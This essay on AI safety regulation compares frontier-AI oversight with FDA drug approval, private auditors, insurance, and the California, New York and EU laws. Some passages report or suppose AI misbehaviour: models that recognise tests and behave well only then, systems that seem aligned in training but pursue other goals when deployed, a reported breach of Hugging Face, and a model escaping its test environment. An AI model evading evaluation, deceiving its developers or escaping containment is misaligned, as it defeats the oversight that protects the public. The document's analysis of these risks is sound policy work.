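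Competition to sell weight-loss pills and injections soon put pressure on the FDA's reviewers. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk both received vouchers when they agreed to cut prices, and that staff rushed to vet them in time for a presidential news conference. Lilly wanted the FDA to check its pill application for completeness in one week instead of the usual 60 days, and the company and the agency settled on two weeks. One person involved told Perrone that chemistry data appeared to be missing, and that a senior official had said it was fine to overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The FDA later approved Lilly's pill and a higher dose of Novo's Wegovy. When both rivals get the same faster review, neither gains much on the other, but the regulator has less time to review each drug.

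Reviewers still challenged some drugs. Reuters reported in January 2026 that they had delayed a Sanofi diabetes drug after several serious side effects and a death. They also questioned whether pain-free time in sunlight was a sound endpoint for bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder. The FDA then refused to approve bitopertin, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher*.

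By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The FDA approved the lung cancer drug zongertinib 44 days after filing. Companies can submit parts of an application early, so such figures may understate the work. The agency has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May. Reuters sources say it has shelved the scheme, but the health department denies this.

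It is too early to know whether these approvals were less safe, since the oldest is only a year old. But conditions at the FDA were poor for fast work. Perrone reports that a fifth of the staff in the agency's drug centre had left within a year, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard told Perrone that reviews of one to two months had no scientific precedent. The consumer group CSPI (2026) published a letter objecting that the timeline endangered consumers and that politics influenced who got a voucher.

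### What the test costs

A test before sale also delays patients' access to useful drugs and makes some drugs too expensive to develop. Companies introduced 233 new drugs in the United States in 1957–61, 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71.

The economist Sam Peltzman blamed the 1962 amendments for the whole decline. In 1973 he fitted a model to the years before 1962, predicted how many new drugs would have followed without the amendments, and treated the shortfall as their effect. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, he estimated that the amendments hurt consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions would.

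The FDA first replied that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. That seems unlikely, because new products' share of drug sales fell from 20% to 5.5%, and Peltzman found that few drugs had been ineffective even before 1962. Stronger replies were that researchers might have exhausted the easy discoveries of the 1950s, and that thalidomide might have made companies and doctors cautious without any new law. Stanley Lebergott argued that companies would have tested fewer risky drugs even if the FDA had done nothing. Peltzman's method could not separate the effects of these causes from the effect of regulation.

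Grabowski and colleagues tried to do so by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not demand proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They attributed the entire British fall to causes other than regulation, and concluded that the amendments had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. Their British data cover only two years before 1962, but the comparison is more convincing than Peltzman's trend. On this evidence, the law caused a large part of the decline but not all of it. (Higher costs per drug also weigh most on small companies.)

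Some of that burden fell on patients. The United States approved no new blood-pressure drugs between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain, according to another article from the Cato Institute. More recently, Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* put the cost of a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines at about a trillion dollars in the United States alone. A pandemic is an extreme case, but it shows that a safety floor that is reasonable in normal times can be very expensive in an emergency.

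Peltzman's argument is mainly about the requirement to prove that a drug works, which Congress added to an existing safety test. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring developers to prove their models useful, which is different from a test for catastrophic risk. Any delay from a catastrophic risk test would still be a drawback, because people would wait longer for whatever a safe model could do.

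### How far AI resembles a drug

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but recommends laying groundwork first. How much of the drug model would apply to AI depends on several features of drugs that AI lacks or only partly shares.

Patients buy the same molecule that went through the trials, and a manufacturer needs permission for important changes. But AI developers revise their models often, and customers connect them to new tools. A regulator could approve one exact version of a model, but would have to decide which changes require a new test.

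Benefits and harms are also easier to measure in medicine, where researchers can count deaths in two randomly chosen groups. Tests can show whether an AI model can help with a cyberattack, but that is only a surrogate endpoint for the chance of a disaster. Accelerated drug approval requires a later trial to check the surrogate, but for catastrophic AI risks, the confirming evidence would come only from an actual catastrophe.

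Most of a drug's harm falls on the people who take it, who also get the benefit and can weigh the two with a doctor. Some drugs also harm others, as when antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. With AI, harm to people other than the user could be the main danger, for instance if a model helped someone build a biological weapon, a risk that Grey and Segerie describe. A trial on users would miss much of that harm.

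Vioxx shows that even a drug trial can fail to predict what happens in wider use. The problem could be worse with AI because a model may behave differently when the situation changes. Grey and Segerie discuss systems that appear to share their developers' goals in training but pursue other goals once deployed. A drug's effect on a patient's heart, by contrast, does not depend on whether the FDA is monitoring it. A failed prediction is also harder to remedy with AI. Merck could withdraw Vioxx, but a developer cannot recall a model whose files the public has already downloaded, and a disaster could be irreversible.

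An unapproved drug mostly endangers the volunteers in its trials, yet since 1962 companies have had to file a plan before those trials begin. After the Hugging Face breach, AI seems to need a similar requirement before testing at least as much as drugs do.

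## Who checks compliance, and what happens when checkers compete

The FDA charges drug companies for its reviews, but a company that dislikes the result cannot take its drug to another US regulator for approval. Under many other safety rules, the firm picks its own assessor and can pick a different one next time. The effective floor is then the one assessors enforce. If the law sets a floor of 0.6 and assessors pass anything above 0.5, developers race as if the floor were 0.5. If assessors become more lenient when they compete for clients, competition among them can lower safety even when the legal floor stays the same.

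Letting developers choose their assessors can weaken a safety floor even when every assessor is honest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Suppose each assessor wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a developer that can quietly try three assessors has a 27% chance of at least one pass for an unsafe model. With eight assessors, the chance is 57%.

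### Garages that lose customers by failing them

Most US states that test cars for emissions leave the job to private garages. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

Pass rates alone would not prove much, because garages in crowded areas may test different cars. The loss of customers is stronger evidence, because it gives a garage with many rivals a motive to be lenient. Drivers value a lenient test, although it is illegal, and everyone else breathes the exhaust. An AI developer and its assessor would be in a similar position if the public bore most of the risk.

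Bennett and colleagues argue that the problem is worse where rules limit competition on price, because garages have fewer legal ways to attract customers. Fixing the fees of AI assessors would therefore not keep them honest if developers could still choose among them. Bennett and colleagues also cite theoretical models in which a single inspector is less corrupt than two competing ones.

### A third rating agency

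Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Moody's and S&P long dominated the business, and legislators and regulators repeatedly called for more competition. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two older agencies' ratings got worse as Fitch grew. The ratings rose, matched investors' view of borrowers less closely, and became less useful for predicting default. Other changes in lending could have caused some of these effects, so Becker and Milbourn compared industries where Fitch gained more business with those where it gained less. In an earlier draft, *Reputation and competition* (2009), they suggested that agencies protect their reputations partly because few competitors can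 enter the market.

To see why competition could weaken that incentive, suppose an assessor has *k* equally valuable clients, one of which deserves to fail.

- If the assessor fails the client, the client leaves and *k* − 1 remain.
- If the assessor passes it, a regulator finds out with probability *q* and bans the assessor, which then loses all *k* clients. On average it keeps (1 − *q*)*k*.

Honesty pays when *k* − 1 is larger than (1 − *q*)*k*, which means

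*q* > 1/*k*.

If two assessors share eight developers equally, a ban deters false passes only if the regulator catches more than a quarter of them. With four assessors, the regulator has to catch more than half. With eight, each assessor has a single client, and a ban alone is never enough.

More developers have the opposite effect if the number of assessors stays the same. With three assessors and three developers, no detection rate is high enough, but with eight developers the regulator needs to catch only about 38% of false passes, because each assessor has more business to lose. This is one of the few ways adding developers could strengthen a safety floor, although the extra business might also attract new assessors.

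The New York garages are a reason not to rely on this effect. They averaged about 2,500 tests each, so they had plenty of other business to lose. Many were lenient anyway, which suggests that the risk of losing a licence over one car was tiny.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its auditor. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%.

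For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers changed three things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements.

In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

The auditors became much more truthful. Harvard Business School's summary puts the difference in false reports at 80%. The plants in this group then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. The drop in pollution matters more for a safety floor, since honest reports are useful only if firms respond to them.

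The auditors in both groups worked under the same law, so the experiment shows that the effective floor can change while the legal floor stays the same. It does not show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers made them together. They also did not vary the number of auditors. But random assignment removes the reason to compete on leniency, since a lenient auditor gets no extra clients.

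A government can check private auditors by repeating only a sample of their measurements, as in Gujarat. This also answers Thomas's objection to private AI auditors. He argues that a government that licenses them must run its own tests to check their work, and so pays for two layers of technical review.

### What the evidence implies for assessors

These studies suggest several rules for assessing AI developers. Someone other than the developer should appoint the assessor. Developers can still provide the money, as drug companies do for the FDA, as long as they cannot withdraw it from an assessor they dislike. A regulator should repeat some tests without warning and receive every result directly, so that a developer cannot discard a failed assessment and try again elsewhere.

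Assessors should also face a penalty when they pass an unsafe model. A ban deters an assessor only if it has enough other business to lose, so an assessor with one or two large clients would also need to face fines or liability for harm. None of the three studies tests liability, so this rule rests more on reasoning about incentives than on data.

A failed test must also lead to action. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the problems they find.

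### California's two laws on AI assessors

In September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI assessors, but neither requires developers to have an assessment. SB 813 creates a state designation, "independent verification organization," for assessors with proven expertise in AI risk. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

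The developer may choose its assessor and pay it at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. The developer must not control the assessor, and the agency must set up procedures for suspending assessors that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent facts.

The ban on payment by results rules out the crudest form of corruption, but an assessor can still hope for repeat business from a satisfied client, which was the motive the New York study pointed to. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may also consider an audit that follows the state's standards, although the audit does not settle the case. This gives developers a reason to want an audit, especially a favourable one.

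An assessor must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. It does not have to report what it found at each developer.

AB 1405 covers auditors who check the internal controls and processes that a developer needs to comply with state law. These audits mostly test compliance with a process floor. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell them, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

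Auditors may not assess their own work or seek a job with the client during the audit. They may not assign someone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the client within the past 12 months. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law has no such ban. (Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules on independence instead.)

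Reasonable pay from the client does not count as a conflict of interest. The auditor gives its report to the client, and the law does not require anyone to send a copy to the state. The agency can investigate complaints, remove auditors from the register and refer them to the Attorney General, but it does not have to repeat a sample of audits.

Under both laws, assessors would therefore compete for clients. The laws deal carefully with conflicts of interest such as shared staff, but they let the developer choose its assessor. Competition may do less harm while audits are voluntary, because a developer that wants to impress customers could prefer a strict assessor. Once audits are compulsory, developers that don't want one have more reason to look for a lenient assessor.

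Congress is considering compulsory independent audits. The FRONTIER Act would base audit requirements on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and CBS News reports that OpenAI supports the bill. The White House accord will test the voluntary approach sooner, because its deadline for hiring outside auditors is a year before California's deadline for finishing its criteria.

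### One testing body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a single testing body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers. At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Formal rules could follow once the tests proved reliable. Fortune (2026) reported that the leading AI companies would fund the body, that independent experts would sit on its board, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) might oversee it.

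Under this design, assessors would not compete for clients. Thomas contrasts FINRA with stock exchanges. A company can choose where to list its shares, and so which rules to follow, but a broker has only FINRA. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, but no broker can punish it by moving to a competitor. A single AI body would have this advantage only once membership was compulsory, because until then a developer could respond to a harsh test by leaving.

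A sole assessor also has weaknesses. An AI body would depend on a few very powerful companies, and under Hassabis's plan the private sector would also supply most of the computing power and technical staff, according to SiliconANGLE. Boeing's experience shows that relying on an industry's own employees for checks is dangerous even without rival assessors. The SEC deals with this risk at FINRA by requiring a majority of independent directors and keeping the final say over rules and penalties.

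Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 without government oversight, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The authority would set testing standards and certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undefined in September.

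If the new body only certifies auditors and lets developers choose among them, auditors will again compete for clients. Li (2026) reported on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the working group had not decided whether the body should also run tests itself. Its first round of assessments was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models.

A government institute has the least need to compete for clients, because it doesn't depend on developers for its income. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but Li reports that some members of the working group doubt it has the resources to keep up. An assessor that lacks staff or computing power can miss a dangerous model even if it isn't lenient.

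Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test each other's models. A rival has no client to please and may be better at finding faults than anyone else. But it could also gain by delaying a competitor's release, or two companies could agree to go easy on each other. A regulator would have to re-check the models that rivals fail as well as those they pass.

### Insurance as enforcement

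A law could also require developers to carry insurance against the harm they cause. Insurers would act as private enforcers, charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them until they improved. Insurers would compete for clients, but one that accepts a dangerous client may have to pay for the damage.

That incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers in the United States offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. The government provides another layer of insurance above that.

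Suppose an AI disaster would do $100 billion of damage and the insurer's liability is capped at $500 million. Cutting the chance of disaster by one percentage point would then prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the insurer only $5 million. An insurer that ignored the risk could also charge less than its careful competitors, and would look more profitable until a disaster happened.

Insurers would also need to measure the risk. Cyber insurers failed for decades to reduce risk, partly because data about firms' defences was secret and soon out of date. Thomas reports that these insurers have recently made progress by requiring well-known precautions, such as installing software updates promptly. Compulsory insurance might similarly improve basic security at the most careless AI developers, but it is less likely to enforce a demanding floor on catastrophic risk.

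| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Check on the assessor | Competition for clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Developer | Developer | State can suspend it | Yes |
| AB 1405 | Developer | Developer | State can investigate complaints | Yes |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | None announced | Yes |
| Hassabis's testing body | No choice once compulsory | Leading developers jointly | Federal overseer, reportedly the SEC | No |
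| Companies' planned authority | Undecided | Undecided | No government oversight | Likely if it only certifies auditors |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Government | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer | Developer, through premiums | Insurer pays for some of its mistakes | Yes |

### When a model recognizes the test

Even an honest assessor can enforce only what its tests reveal. Volkswagen installed software that detected when a car was being tested for emissions and turned on the pollution controls. On the road, some of its diesel engines emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports research that found fierce competition leads to more cheating of this kind.

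An AI model might behave differently when tested, even if nobody programmed it to. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 10% of relevant situations, but detects nine out of ten tests and behaves well in all of those. The assessor would measure a rate of 1%. If the law allowed 2%, the model would pass even though its actual rate was five times the legal limit.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. For AI, the equivalent would be comparing test results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, including use inside the company. Assessors could also disguise their tests and change them often, but that costs money, and an assessor that depends on the developer for its next contract has little reason to spend it.

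## What California, New York and the European Union require of AI developers

An assessor can hold a developer only to what the law requires. The main laws on frontier developers are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. All three require developers to document how they manage the most severe risks. None sets a limit on how much risk a model may pose, though the EU's comes closest.

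### California

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

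A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could be dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal use. The company must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses.

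The plan covers catastrophic risks, which are foreseeable risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. An incident counts only if the model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded human control.

The law does not specify how small these risks must be or which tests a developer must run. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A company that used no outside assessors could apparently comply by disclosing that.

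The strictest duty is to follow the plan, so a company that promises in its plan to stop work when a model crosses some threshold has to stop. But the company chooses the threshold, and it may change the plan at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### New York

An early version of New York's bill, in the State Senate's records, contained a level floor that was later removed. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The bill would also have required annual independent audits and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, but developers could not have chosen the standard themselves.

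The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 still required safeguards against unreasonable risk, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected to its broad obligations, which it imposed "without adequate specificity". Her objection is fair for a phrase like "unreasonable risk", which gives developers no number to aim for. But the amendments she signed in March 2026 removed the standard instead of making it more specific.

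The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's. It differs in three main ways:

- Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California gives them 15 days.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law, and may consider further reporting and publication duties.
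- A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs.

The disclosure statement works like a registration. Its listed contents are names, addresses, owners and contacts, with no test results.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the amendment also replaced a definition of "large" based on computing with one based on revenue. This is a serious gap for a policy that adds competitors, because a well-funded start-up can train a frontier model long before it has $500 million of annual revenue. In either state, such a start-up would only have to publish the basic report on each model and report serious incidents, and the main fines would not apply to it. If five such start-ups joined three established developers, none of the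 five would need a safety plan until the year after its revenue passed the threshold.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue for the model's provider. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, to reduce the risks it finds, and to keep the model secure.

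A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies that sign it can show that they comply with the Act by following it, and other companies must show compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that deals with catastrophic harm. It requires a company to define tiers of dangerous capability and explain how it will decide, with a safety margin, whether a model's risks are acceptable. The company may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and hold back or withdraw the model if necessary. Because the rule covers development and use, it also applies to models the company does not release.

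This is a level floor, but the developer sets the level and measures whether its model meets it. Unlike in California, a regulator receives the full reasoning. The developer must send its report on each model to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it first sends an interim version and the office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

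The Code requires a company's security to be able to stop at least a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no prior access to the company. This is the only duty in the three regimes for which someone other than the developer has set a level of protection against a catastrophic risk. The duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download, and it ends if the developer makes its own model available for download.

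The Code also suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. A minimum like this would prevent the two companies in Bores's story, which shorten their tests from six months to one month, from going below about four weeks. But the Code gives this as an example of adequate time, so a company could argue for less.

Many other duties refer to the "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond ordinary best practice. This safety floor rises when anyone invents a better method, even if competition discourages most firms from adopting it. An extra developer could therefore raise safety at the others by inventing such a method.

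| | California | New York (from 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for most duties | $500 million for most duties | None, but simpler duties for small firms |
| Before or at release | Publish a report on the model | Publish a report on the model; have a disclosure statement on file | Test the model; under the Code, find its risks acceptable and report to the AI Office |
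| Publication | Safety plan and model reports | Safety plan and model reports | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of the plan and reports where needed to reduce risk |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Security | Describe how the company protects unreleased models | Describe how the company protects unreleased models | Adequate protection; under the Code, against at least the attacker described above |
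| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and the new state office | European Commission's AI Office |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |

Sorting the duties by kind shows how rarely these laws set a level.

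| Duty | Where it applies | Kind of floor |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and model reports | California, New York | Disclosure |
| Report incidents | All three | Disclosure |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | California, New York | Disclosure |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | California, New York | Disclosure |
| File a disclosure statement | New York | Disclosure |
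| Document models and summarize training content | EU | Disclosure |
| Review the safety plan every year | California, New York, EU Code | Process |
| Protect employees who report dangers | California | Process |
| Test models and reduce the risks found | EU | Process |
| Use outside evaluators, with some exceptions | EU Code | Process |
| Follow the company's own safety plan | California, New York, EU Code | Process or level, as the developer chooses |
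| Proceed only if risks are acceptable | EU Code | Level, at a height the developer chooses |
| Protect models against a defined attacker | EU Code | Level, at a height the Code fixes |

### Promises that developers write for themselves

A law that enforces every promise may not weaken the racing effect if developers choose what to promise. In the Armstrong race where no team knows any team's capability and *μ* = *e* = 1, each developer chooses a safety level of 0.33 when there are three developers and 0.125 when there are eight. If a law required them to announce their levels at the same time and then keep to them, they would announce these same levels, because keeping a promise of greater safety would slow them down as much as choosing greater safety without one. Every developer would comply, but going from three developers to eight would reduce safety as much as it would without the law.

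A company's promise could help if it still held after conditions changed. Three developers that had committed to 0.33 would then stay there when five more arrived. Under SB 53, however, each could publish a weaker plan and cite the new competitors as the reason.

The duty to follow the plan can also discourage precise promises. A developer that promises six months of testing breaks the law if it does only five, but it could probably do just one month legally if it had promised "appropriate" testing instead. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may limit vague promises, depending on how strictly the new office interprets it.

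Publication could also intensify the race by revealing how close rivals are, and California and New York have no uniform safety floor to counteract this. The effect is probably small, since developers already advertise their models' test scores. The EU avoids some of this effect by having companies send their most sensitive information only to the AI Office, including their plans for developing a model over the next six months.

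The main argument for these laws is that they make promises easier to enforce and compare. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its published plan or mislead the public about it, whereas the White House commitments of 2023 were not legally binding. Companies must all cover the same ten subjects, so an outsider can see which ones haven't addressed security or internal use. California's legislators found that the major developers already published such plans, but that some companies' reporting was inadequate. The law may therefore raise standards most at companies that used to disclose the least.

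Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Regulating too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose what they find, so that later laws can be better informed. On this view, the lack of a level floor is a stage in developing those laws. This is a reasonable approach when nobody can yet measure the standard to be set, but the paper does not claim that SB 53 neutralizes competition in the meantime.

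Disclosure could also help developers restrain each other, because a rival that changes its plan has to publish the change within 30 days. But this requirement doesn't reveal when a company quietly ignores its plan. An employee is more likely to expose that, which makes California's whistleblower protection one of the more useful parts of the law.

The fines are much too small to remove the temptation to break the rules. For a developer with $10 billion of annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 53 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover equals 11 days' revenue for any company large enough that 3% exceeds the alternative cap of €15 million. The AI Office can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Withdrawal threatens what the company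 stands to gain from the model, as refusing to approve a drug does, but it comes after the model has reached the market.

### What happened in the first year

Developers have published safety plans. Anthropic described its own shortly before SB 53 took effect, and praised the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". If a company already had such a plan, the law may be enforceable against it without changing what it does.

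The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated it when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had raised cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The allegation doesn't establish a violation, but the case illustrates a weakness of letting developers write their own rules. A developer accused of breaking a plan it wrote can argue about what the plan meant.

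SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face that summer, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is partly because of how the law defines a "critical safety incident". A developer's loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, or amounts to a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer can count, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED described a separate OpenAI incident, in which an unreleased model escaped an isolated test environment and posted to the website GitHub. In contrast to SB 53, the EU's Code requires a company to report a serious cyberattack by its model within five days, whether or not it hurts anyone.

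State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well companies comply. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymized summary of incidents is not due until 2027, and New York's is due in 2028. State lawmakers told Mission Local in September that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law. This is awkward for a law whose main purpose is transparency, though publishing details of a security failure could help attackers.

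Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs stronger arrangements for testing models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also list basic choices the state has yet to settle, such as which companies to cover and how detailed safety plans should be. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has since joined OpenAI. On 18 November the Governor of California announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), which suggests the state may go beyond disclosure.

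In Europe, the AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The maximum fines apply to a provider's worldwide business (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The office calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers only when talking is not enough. The number of fines in the first few months would therefore be a poor measure of whether companies have changed their behaviour.

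The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office's staffing may matter more. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, and recommended 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit, or about 7 to 20 per company. They also warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the computing threshold, which would spread the same staff very thinly unless the Commission narrowed the rules.

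### How uniform the floors are

California and New York now have a nearly uniform floor for large developers. Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 inspired the Illinois law. Where the states differ, a company operating in all of them must meet the strictest rule. New York's 72-hour deadline will in practice apply to an incident that California would let a company report after two weeks.

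The EU's floor is less uniform because its most specific duties are in a voluntary Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and China's DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list of signatories. A company that has not signed must still assess and reduce systemic risks, but it has not accepted the Code's deadlines or its minimum standard for the attackers that security must stop.

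Similar duties have not produced similar levels of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral came last although it had signed the full Code, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh after signing the safety chapter. The grades depend on reviewers' judgements, and the index appeared in July, before the AI Office could fine anyone, so it is most useful as a baseline. If the weakest signatories catch up over the next year or two, that would be some evidence that an enforceable floor improves safety at the weakest firms, but it would not show that the number of competitors matters less.

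### Federal rules and the power to override the states

A federal law could create a single safety floor for the United States. OpenAI asked Congress for pre-deployment evaluations in September 2026. These would hold all developers to the same minimum standard if someone other than the developer set the pass mark.

The FRONTIER Act would instead let a regulator decide case by case how high to set the safety floor. This is more flexible than a fixed standard, but it gives developers a reason to lobby the regulator, as Boeing did with the FAA. The government-set standards in the SAFE AI Act come closest to the uniform floor in the race model.

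Both bills were still pending in early December 2026. They will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

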